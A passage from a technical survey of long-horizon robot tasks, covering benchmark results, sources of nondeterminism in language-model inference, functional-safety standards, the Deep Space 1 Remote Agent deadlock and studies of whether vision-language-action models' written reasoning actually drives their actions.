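Recent images help because a single image often doesn't show whether the robot has just put an object down or is about to pick it up. The progress network is trained on elapsed time in the demonstrations, so its top level means that the scene looks like the last eleventh of a demonstration. This usually indicates that the step worked, but doesn't confirm it.

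Better monitoring had almost no further benefit in this experiment. When the researchers replaced the progress network with the simulator's perfect record, the average number of completed steps rose only from 7.350 to 7.374. In the hardest setting, picking up objects, the robot still completed only 2.2 of 10 steps. In tests on a physical robot, the researchers attributed 87.7% of 65 failures to errors in movement and 6.1% to errors in judging progress. In terms of the formula, detection was already good, but too few attempts succeeded.

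*One Policy* reports a similar result. GPT-6.1 Sol watched the cameras and called in GPT-6 Astra for short recoveries whenever the learned policy made no progress. A ten-second review window was too short to reveal repeated failures, so the researchers extended it to 30 seconds. They found no gain they could attribute to the interventions. The score stayed at zero on two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, because control always returned to a policy that could not do the precise step.

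A monitor that checks for errors can also raise false alarms. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a language model monitors a learned policy and corrects it. The team had to replace its usual 27-billion-parameter model with a two-billion-parameter one to fit a competition's memory limit. The smaller model sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily. The monitored system completed 32.05% of tasks, compared with 30.95% for the team's separate entry without a monitor.

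### Failures particular to long tasks

A missed grasp can happen in a task of any length. The following failures become likely only when a task has many stages:

| Failure | Typical example | Designs most prone to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost progress | The robot cannot tell which stage it has reached | End-to-end policies with little memory |
| Repeated steps | It wipes a clean surface again, or keeps trying the same bad grasp | End-to-end policies, and language-model agents that misjudge the scene |
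| False belief that a step is done | It moves on although the drawer never opened | Symbolic plans run open loop, and learned progress monitors |
| Missed completion | It has placed the bread but does not move on | Learned progress monitors |
| Incomplete plan | One object is missing from the list of steps | Language-model planners |
| Unrecoverable state | Both hands are full and the fridge is closed | All designs, especially policies that do not look ahead |

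Robots often lose track of their progress in housework because many stages look alike. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, note that 17 of the 100 tasks in the BEHAVIOR Challenge start in the same kitchen, so the first image does not show which task the robot is doing. They trained separate add-on weights for groups of tasks with different starting rooms, which raised full-task success from 21.3% to 26.9%. They also gave the policy an estimate of its current stage. Estimating the stage from images gave 26.9% success, slightly better than the 25.2% from assuming that stages pass at a fixed rate. A correct stage estimate does not always prevent errors. In one task, the *One Policy* team confirmed that its policy had the correct stage but sometimes still picked up books before positioning the box for them.

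Counting is a clear test of whether a robot can track its progress. One task in RMBench, the set of memory tasks on which Wen and colleagues based their benchmark, is to press buttons a prescribed number of times. π0.5 alone never succeeded, while Orchestra, which keeps a list of completed steps, succeeded in 97% of trials. An ordinary symbolic program would also do this easily, provided its sensors registered each press.

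A policy can wrongly treat a task as finished because of its training data. In many BEHAVIOR demonstrations, the operator kept moving the robot after completing the task. The *One Policy* team's 2025 policy learned from those extra frames and often stopped before reaching the goal. The team removed the frames for 2026. On ten tasks reviewed in both years, failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13 episodes to about 7, although better stage labels may also have helped. Dexterity failures stayed at around 30, partly because more attempts reached the difficult movements. Language-model agents can make a similar error. GPT-6 Astra sometimes looped when a task looked complete but was not.

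Incomplete plans are harder to notice because every step can succeed. When Wen and colleagues asked their robot to put everything in the bin, the language model listed one snack bag twice and left out a box. Checking each step would have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest adding a comparison of the final scene with the original instruction, which would have revealed the missed box.

Planners have their clearest advantage in avoiding unrecoverable states. A planner rejects picking up the cube before opening the drawer because it can work out the consequences. The policy in *One Policy* sometimes reached a closed fridge with both hands full and got stuck, since no demonstrator had been in that position. But a planner can avoid only the dead ends in its model. In the same simulated house, the robot also fell over, commonly after stumbling on an object, and few PDDL domains include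 an operator for falling.

### What current benchmarks measure

LIBERO-Long, the most widely reported test of long manipulation tasks, has ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. Most have only two main parts, so they are long mainly in comparison with tasks in the other LIBERO suites. Liu and colleagues list success rates of 53.7% for OpenVLA, a 2024 model, 87.6% for the later VLA-0, and 92.4% for their own storyboard policy. The Coarse-to-Control method has reached 95%, so the test is close to saturated.

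Liu and colleagues report that their policy's success rate fell to 37.7% without any storyboard, 62.0% with captions alone and 68.4% with pictures alone. Their network therefore depends heavily on the storyboard, but long tasks do not necessarily require one, because VLA-0 reached 87.6% without an explicit plan.

High scores on LIBERO can also reflect memorised layouts. Two test suites published in October 2025 test for this by changing the tasks. LIBERO-PRO alters the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% in its hardest setting, and some carried out the same movements when the instruction was nonsense. On LIBERO-Plus, scores fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting pose. Both suites tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the best current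 policies may do better. Still, a standard LIBERO-Long score is weak evidence of how well a policy will work in a kitchen where objects have been moved.

Systems also score close to the maximum on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 short two-armed tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* lists several systems that score between 93% and 96%, with almost no loss when the lighting, clutter and table height vary. RMBench is harder. Orchestra averages 68.2% on nine RMBench tasks, compared with 42.0% for the next best system, and no system exceeds 20% on a task of swapping T-shaped blocks. The Orchestra figures come from the group that built the system.

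The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) is the most demanding of these tests and has the best controls. It has 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes, with 20,000 human demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours. The average demonstration lasts almost six minutes, and the robot may take up to 1.5 times the average human time. Each attempt is scored by the share of the task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies, while full-task success requires all of them. Teams first evaluate themselves on public versions of the tasks, and the organisers then run the top entries on 20 hidden versions of each task. The rules allow one attempt per version and forbid teams from assembling a result from their best attempts.

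He and colleagues, who came second, give the official hidden-test results for 2026. The 2025 winner's result comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*:

| Entry | Tasks | Average score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner, The North Star | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 second, IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
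| 2026 third, Cyber | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026 fourth, Anyverse | 100 | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 2026 fifth, Autolab | 100 | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 2026 sixth, XYRobot | 100 | 0.484 | 28.9% |

Full-task success almost quadrupled in a year, and easier tasks do not explain the improvement. On public versions of the 50 original tasks, He and colleagues' system succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, even though the winner was allowed more time. The best robot still fails more than half of its attempts, so the benchmark leaves plenty of room to measure further improvement.

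In many of the remaining failures, the robot seems able to do the task, but not reliably. When He and colleagues took the best result for each public version from all their past evaluations, success reached 79.5%. Some configuration of their robot had therefore completed most of these tasks at least once, although the figure is not a fair measure of any one system. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports similarly uneven results across tasks, which its team measured on the public versions. The robot completed 11 tasks in all ten attempts, including cooking hot dogs and installing a modem. When storing food, it satisfied 84% of the goal conditions on average but finished the task only once in ten attempts.

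## Determinism and its value for safety

A robot that stores the food properly in one attempt out of ten is hard to trust, and much of the appeal of symbolic systems is that they are supposed to do the same thing every time. It is less clear whether this makes a robot safer, because people use "deterministic" for three different properties. A system is deterministic in the strict sense if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is bounded if its output always stays within known limits, and correct if its output is right for the situation.

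Suppose a robot arm has to slow down when someone is near. A common limit is 250 millimetres per second, which ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has long used for reduced-speed operation. Here are two controllers:

```
A:  speed = 2500 mm/s                      (the programmer meant 250)
B:  speed = min(random value from 100 to 400, 250) mm/s
```

Controller A is deterministic but always moves the arm at ten times the speed limit. Controller B is unpredictable but can never command a speed above 250. This bound does not make B correct, because 250 may be much too fast if the arm is holding a knife.

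Determinism helps with testing because an engineer can reproduce an error at will, fix it, and run the same test again to confirm the repair. But a robot's inputs almost never repeat exactly, so testers still have to sample many situations. If 300 varied trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could be about 1%, whether the controller is deterministic or random.

### Variation in learned systems

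The random noise from which π0.7 builds each movement is the most obvious source of variation, and it is easy to remove. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced the noise in several robot policies with one constant set of numbers, which they found by trying many candidates. With their sampling method, the starting noise is the policy's only source of randomness, so fixing it makes the policy deterministic. It also raised success on 46 of 51 tasks, by up to 79 percentage points in simulation. But a deterministic policy can still be wrong if the constant is badly chosen. In a test where a robot steers past three rows of obstacles, 300 different constants led to a wide range of routes, only some of which the researchers wanted.

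Language models that write plans usually pick each token at random, weighted by its calculated probability. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the model always take the most probable token. Engineers can also keep the randomness but make it repeatable. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a method that calculates the random numbers from a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

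Temperature 0 should guarantee identical answers, but in practice it often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

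The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result:

```
(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1
```

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to the way servers combine requests from many users into batches. Processors split up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a model's calculations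 normally give identical results if the server handles exactly the same set of requests.

The company fixed this by splitting each sum the same way whatever the batch size. For example, a sum over 1,000 items always becomes three groups of 256 and one of 232, even if four groups of 250 would suit the processor better. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary one.

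This slowdown has kept the fix from becoming standard. LMSYS reduced it to about 34% on average, but still recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output could slow a whole batch, cutting the server's throughput by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, however. *CoRun* (2026) controls the sizes of the calculations instead of replacing the code that performs them, and achieves 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-independent approach.

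The deterministic modes also have limits. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, by comparing the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. The scores matched in every comparison for Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, but all four deterministic configurations tested with Gemma 3 4B produced mismatches, both when the batch changed and when the program reused earlier calculations. *DiFR* (2025) points out that even a mode that works perfectly gives identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same.

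Robots that send requests to a shared server are the most exposed to this problem. A robot that runs its policy on its own computer, one request at a time, should largely avoid it, because the batch size never changes. Once its developers also fix the noise, most of the remaining variation comes from the cameras and their surroundings.

### Variation in symbolic systems

Symbolic systems have their own sources of variation. Sensor noise can change the facts a planner starts from, even when the scene stays the same. A planner such as LAMA, which keeps improving its plan until time runs out, may return a longer plan if another program is using the processor. In programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share data, the result can depend on which thread reaches the shared data first.

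NASA ran into both kinds of timing problem when it put a symbolic planner in charge of a spacecraft.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including a control program called the Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts. A planner turned general goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. An executive managed several of these tasks at once and broke them down into commands. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to work out what had failed, and suggested repairs. Engineers wrote all the models by hand.

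Two years before the flight, in April and May 1997, NASA researchers checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker that explores every order in which a model's threads can take turns. A test run tries only one. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) reports that the team condensed about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model, which took around 12 person-weeks. The team found five errors using SPIN. Four involved threads interrupting each other in unexpected ways, and the developers thought testing would probably have missed them.

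One of these errors had the following pattern:

```
repeat:
    if nothing has happened since the last check:
                                  ← an event at this point goes unnoticed
        sleep until something happens
    deal with whatever happened
```

The thread checks for new events and goes to sleep if it finds none. If an event arrives between the check and the sleep, the thread misses it. The researchers recommended putting the check and the decision to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

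Engineers also tested the Remote Agent conventionally, with hundreds of simulated scenarios and over 300 hours of system-level tests on a copy of the flight system. Late in the preparations, they found that the planner would fail to produce a plan within its time limit at about 0.5% of possible starting times. They prepared a procedure for that case and went ahead.

The Remote Agent took control of its spacecraft on 17 May 1999. Its planner soon worried the team by backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the day before, under what they believed were identical conditions, though it still produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file of target asteroids that differed between the spacecraft and the ground. The planner had behaved differently because it received a different input, not because of any randomness.

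The more serious problem appeared at about seven the next morning, when the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two threads in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, which is called a deadlock. One of them had missed an event that occurred between its check and its going to sleep, as in the 1997 error. This error was in a different part of the program, written after the SPIN study ended. The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground.

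The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and controllers stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete. By late afternoon the team had found the cause, and they quickly wrote a patch. The mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight and ran it on Friday, 21 May. During that run, a sensor message was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its remaining objectives.

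That same Friday, Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center took the executive's source code and tried to find the deadlock over the weekend. They knew only that it involved communication between a planning process and an executive process. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of those lines, and on Sunday the model checker found the deadlock. An unfamiliar error might have taken them longer, because several members of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997.

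The flight is a useful test of Oruganti and colleagues' claim that one verified OntoAgent trace "fully characterizes the system's behavior for a given scenario". The Remote Agent had completed the relevant step successfully thousands of times, but none of those traces showed what would happen when two threads ran in an unusual order. HARMONIC's reasoning and motor layers also run asynchronously, so the claim holds only if "scenario" includes the exact timing of every message, and a scenario that specific is unlikely to happen twice.

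### What safety standards require

Oruganti and colleagues also argue that certification requires "bounded, verifiable behavior", and that the randomness of language models rules this out even at temperature 0. The hosted models they tested do sometimes vary at temperature 0, although their description of the experiment calls that setting "deterministic". But this variation comes largely from how companies run the models, and they could remove it by running them more slowly. That change alone is unlikely to make a language model certifiable, so randomness is probably not the main obstacle.

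IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related electronic systems, does not forbid randomness, but it limits how often hardware may fail at random. At the second of its four safety levels, for example, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The standard treats design errors differently. It defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process or operating procedures can eliminate. The extra zero in controller A would cause such a failure. Engineers usually cannot measure the probability of these mistakes, so they try to prevent them by specifying what the software must do, reviewing the design against that specification and testing the result.

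Learned policies fit this process badly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, lists several reasons, including the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage. Both problems would remain in a network with fixed weights and no random noise. The document describes rigorously tested behaviour as "ideally deterministic and repeatable" as part of a warning about systems that keep changing after testing. A policy trained with Recap doesn't change while the robot works, though each new version would need retesting.

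Oruganti and colleagues have a better argument when they write that nobody can certify a system whose failures they cannot predict or bound. This requirement applies whether or not a system is random, and current language models do have trouble meeting it. But OntoAgent would have to meet it too. An assessor would need to examine its scripts and ontology as well as its program, since any of them can contain errors.

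Little guidance on certifying AI itself is settled. According to TR 5469, the mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some prohibit it. The testing company Nemko explains that TR 5469 is only advisory. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements for use alongside the existing standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. TS 22440 is coming out in parts, and the Serbian standards body ISS's page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists the part containing examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

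Robot manufacturers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping AI out of the safety function. In IEC 61508, a safety function is one that achieves or maintains a safe state in a specific hazardous event, such as a person coming too close to a moving arm. Typically, a laser scanner detects the person and a small safety controller slows the arm or cuts power to its motors, whatever the main program has commanded. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states the requirements for such functions more explicitly than the previous edition. These requirements apply to the scanner, the safety controller and the means of stopping the arm, so the program that plans the task can be far more complicated without having to meet them. TR 5469 covers this arrangement, and the British standards body BSI lists it within the scope of the new series.

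As a similar safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut down the Remote Agent completely. The two main remaining risks to the mission were that it would issue improper commands or use too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth. The team tested specifically for both.

A separate safety system works best when stopping is safe. A humanoid that loses motor power may fall on someone, and a robot that has stopped can still be holding a hot pan over a child. A scanner also cannot detect that the robot has brought Daniel the wrong thermostat, which might later let the engine overheat. Protection against that kind of harm depends on the planner, the knowledge it uses and the people who check its work.

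### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a planner, this can mean proving that every plan it returns is valid, or that a program solves every problem in a domain, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Lean. Such proofs hold only for the operators as written.

A model checker can prove that no possible order of events will deadlock the program that carries out the plan. The 1997 models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN explored each in 20 seconds or less. However, its results applied only to these simplified models. Havelund and colleagues had limited the number of tasks and left out many details, and they had not proved that every error in the Lisp code would also appear in the models. The Lisp program could therefore have contained errors even if SPIN had found none.

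Bernard and colleagues concluded that the Remote Agent's reasoning engines were worth verifying thoroughly, because later missions could reuse them unchanged and share the cost. Each spacecraft's models would still need their own checks. OntoAgent would suit the same approach, with its program verified thoroughly once and its scripts checked for each job, because the program changes less between jobs than the scripts do. Language models may also make this work much cheaper than it was in 1997, because they can now write many of the proofs.

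Proofs about large neural networks are also possible, but the properties proved tend to be modest. Qin and colleagues proved that Vosti, their program for running language models, is deterministic. They showed that scheduling requests and reusing stored results never change the input to a calculation, and that each calculation performs the same operations in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler works correctly. Vosti's outputs also matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It ran faster than vLLM's deterministic mode in most of the uses they tested, but slower than SGLang's. Qin and colleagues note that these results don't show that the model's answers are right.

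Proving something about a network's answers is much harder. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, for example that a network would never advise a turn in certain situations. Each network had 300 hidden units and took a handful of numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but they mostly show that very small changes to a particular picture do not alter its label. π0.7 is far larger than the collision-avoidance networks, with nearly five billion parameters and input from up to four cameras.

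Size is one difficulty, and defining the property to be proved is another. To prove that a policy never moves a robot's arm towards a person, engineers would have to define, in terms of pixels, every image that contains a person. If they could do that reliably, they would have solved much of the perception problem that led them to use a neural network.

A limit on the output is far easier to verify. The proof that controller B never commands more than 250 millimetres per second takes one line, and it would still hold if a neural network chose the speed instead of a random generator. Engineers would then have to establish that the motors obey the command and that the limit is low enough.

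## Tracing a robot's decision back to its reasons

Proofs and limits that engineers establish in advance do not explain a particular mistake afterwards. Suppose the robot on the ship comes back with a part, and Daniel, the mechanic, asks, "Why did you fetch that part?" The answer he can get depends on how the robot chose its actions:

| Type of system | What Daniel could get | What remains unknown |
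|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | You asked for a new thermostat, the fetching script required a description, you gave one, and this object matched it | Whether the camera identified the object correctly |
| Planner with separate modules | A log: the detector labelled object 14 "thermostat", the planner chose to pick it up, the grasp program chose a grip | Why the detector chose that label |
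| Language model, or VLA that writes out its reasoning | "I picked up the thermostat because the engine is overheating" | Whether this reason affected the choice |
| End-to-end policy | Camera images, motor commands and millions of internal numbers | What the numbers mean |

Module logs from TiPToP, a planner-based system, have already helped its developers work out which module caused a failure.

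### Records that people can query

Oruganti and colleagues' interface for OntoAgent shows the conversation, the robot's agenda, a full transcript of its reasoning and its symbolic descriptions of detected objects. The transcript is good evidence of why the robot made a decision because the program used those same entries to make it.

After months of work, an engineer also needs a way to search such records. KnowRob, a knowledge system from Michael Beetz's research group at the University of Bremen, stores each task as an episodic memory with two linked parts. One is a symbolic narrative of the robot's actions, with their times, the objects involved and the larger task each action served. The other contains the recorded data, such as camera images and joint positions. People query the memory in Prolog, a logic programming language. In simplified form, Daniel's question might become:

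```
find Action, Task, Start and End such that
    Action is a grasp
    Action was performed on part_14
    Action is a step of Task
    Action lasted from Start to End
```

The result might be a grasp that began at 10:42:07 as part of fetching a thermostat. The engineer could then retrieve the images from just before that time and look at the part.

This query finds the purpose of the grasp, but not which of the robot's many stored facts affected the decision. W. Lewis Johnson tackled that problem in 1994 with Debrief, an explanation system for simulated fighter pilots built in Soar. Debrief recalled the situation behind a pilot's decision, changed a detail, and ran the decision again. If the outcome changed, that detail was one of the reasons. In the ship job, an engineer could delete the service log and check whether the robot still diagnosed a faulty thermostat.

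All these records start from symbols, which a perception model may have assigned wrongly. If the camera system labels a pressure sensor as a thermostat and gives it matching features, OntoAgent will pick it up, and every later line of the trace will follow correctly from that label. An engineer can still use the trace to see that the label needs examining rather than the script. Stored images can show that the label was wrong, but explaining why an image-recognition network chose it is much harder. For a VLA, the whole decision is hard to explain for the same reason.

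### Reasoning that VLAs write or draw

Some VLAs produce readable reasoning before they act. For example, Interleaved Vision-Language Reasoning, the storyboard policy from Liu and colleagues, generates captions such as "grasp the mug by its handle".

The policy learned from storyboards that the researchers made automatically. Software divided each human demonstration into stages wherever the images indicated a change, and kept the last frame of each stage as its picture. A vision-language model then wrote the captions, so they describe its interpretation of what the demonstrator did and don't record why. Daniel could learn from a storyboard that the robot meant to pick up the thermostat, but probably not why it chose that one.

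It is also hard to tell which part of the storyboard the robot is using. The policy has no marker for its current stage, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the link between storyboard and movement is perfectly interpretable. Hiding 30% of the text lowered the policy's average success by 3.3 percentage points, and hiding 30% of the pictures lowered it by 5.5. The policy evidently uses both, though its training included incomplete storyboards. Even so, a given caption may have had no effect on a given movement.

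*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. The storyboards are clearly functional. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the outcome of the robot's actions the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap". The most direct test of faithfulness, which resembles Debrief's method, is to change the reasoning, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes.

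### Does the reasoning cause the action?

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short text before every ten actions. They used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the camera image alone does not reveal the goal. The researchers swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. "Turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes under each condition and counted success on the original task:

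| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Text the policy wrote from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the text affects the action. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and improved it on all ten tasks. But the text is only part of the cause. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, and the actual gap was 38. In an earlier run on the other three LIBERO suites, where the robot depends less on language to identify the goal, swapping names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3.2 to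 6.2 points.

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had found that its policy could often succeed without its reasoning text. A version trained only on demonstrations had a 96.8% success rate across LIBERO. Hiding its reasoning reduced this to 96.5%, while random text reduced it to 85.1%. These results are compatible with Trinh and colleagues' findings, because a policy that can get the goal from its instruction does not need the text but may still be misled by it.

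Yin and colleagues then trained the policy further by rewarding it for completing tasks, which made the reasoning somewhat more useful. When they restricted the joints of the simulated robot, success fell by 32.0 points before this training and 24.4 points after it. Hiding the reasoning from the retrained policy increased the drop to 27.7 points. The reasoning therefore accounts for about three points of the 7.6-point improvement.

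Results from self-driving cars are less encouraging. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving VLAs and measured how far the planned path moved. Any rewording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

```
effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase
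```

Rewriting the stated decision of Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's driving model, changed its path at most 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text averaged about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler averaged about 16%. Those two models depended more on having some meaningful text than on its specific content. Losing every camera is a drastic change, so 19% is not negligible, but it is a small effect for something that is supposed to be the reason for the manoeuvre.

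Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the path. AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvres were slight nudges within a lane, which a bend in the road could mask, so the true mismatch may be smaller. AutoVLA's text is a good guide to the car's direction, but its content hardly affects the path, so an investigator could not treat it as the cause.

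In a further test, the researchers took an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped vehicle, and erased it from the camera images. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always match that reasoning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that driving models changed their decisions about as often when irrelevant objects were hidden as when relevant ones were, while people changed theirs only for relevant objects. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what was causing a car's behaviour in real traffic scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. A model's score did not predict how accurate its paths were, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

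Training can make the reasoning and the path agree more often. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate network to detect contradictions between the scene, the written reasoning and the path, then rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. On roads in Germany, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but the average path error rose by about 4%.

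They also tested whether this helped with unusual dangers by inserting hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five successes against three, too few to establish an improvement. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency "does not certify the underlying computation". A policy could produce a consistent explanation and still choose its movement in some other way.

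### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a VLA's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an action. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders for this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. These extra networks re-express the activations as a list of features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something recognisable, such as closing the gripper.

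Jin and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at key moments in a movement, then switched them off one at a time. In OpenVLA, this reduced success on LIBERO from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features had no effect. In π0.5, switching off single features in the vision-language backbone had little effect, but switching off one highly ranked feature in the action expert usually reduced success from 96% to almost zero. This shows that the policy depends on the feature, but it doesn't show what the feature represents.

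Some changes had more specific effects. Strengthening either of two features by half made the simulated robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher while still finishing every task. But one of those features came from a random sample, so the ranking is far from a reliable guide. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations from part of π0.5's action expert during one task, then inserted them when the robot had a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The effect was much weaker in some other models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

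Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. They take this as evidence that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates, which would help explain why VLAs fail when objects move. But the recording came from a robot reaching for the old position, so this result is not surprising. Without the recording, the policy went to the object's new position. The experiment is stronger evidence of where the network holds its target than of the policy ignoring the scene.

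Finding information in a network also does not prove that the network used it. Grant and colleagues could identify what kind of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, using only its activations. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

In an accident investigation, these methods are mainly useful for testing hypotheses. Suppose a VLA fetched the wrong part, and investigators suspect it reached for where thermostats usually were in its training data. If they had the exact model and a recording of its inputs, including the random noise, they could reproduce the decision. They could then edit the images to move the part, or change the instruction, and see what the robot would have done, which could provide strong evidence about what the decision depended on. Inserting activations is less informative about a particular accident, because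 it shows what an altered network does. Grant and colleagues themselves write that there is no principled way to understand why a VLA-driven robot failed other than observing its behaviour.

### Do explanations help people?

Readable reasoning can help people correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Michał Zawalski and others in which human feedback was used to rewrite a policy's reasoning once per attempt. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. This benefit requires only that the policy follow the corrected reasoning, even if the original reasoning was not faithful.

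Explanations can also help people without technical training diagnose a failure. In 2021, Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova studied a robot that failed while picking up and placing household objects. People were best at identifying the problem and a solution when the explanation included the context of the failure and the robot's previous actions. A symbolic log already contains much of this information.

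Explanations can help some people and hinder others. In 2021, Rohan Paleja, Matthew Gombolay and colleagues tested explanations of an AI teammate's behaviour in the video game Minecraft. Novices benefited, but experts performed worse, apparently because following the explanations took more attention than it was worth. Explanations can also affect trust. In 2019, Mark Edmonds and colleagues found that people trusted a bottle-opening robot more after watching a live display of its internal decisions than after reading a text summary. But trust is useful only if the robot deserves it, and a fluent explanation that misrepresents how the robot decided could increase trust just as easily. For example, a passenger who believed Alpamayo-1.5's statements about left and right would often expect the wrong movement.

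### What EU law requires robots to record

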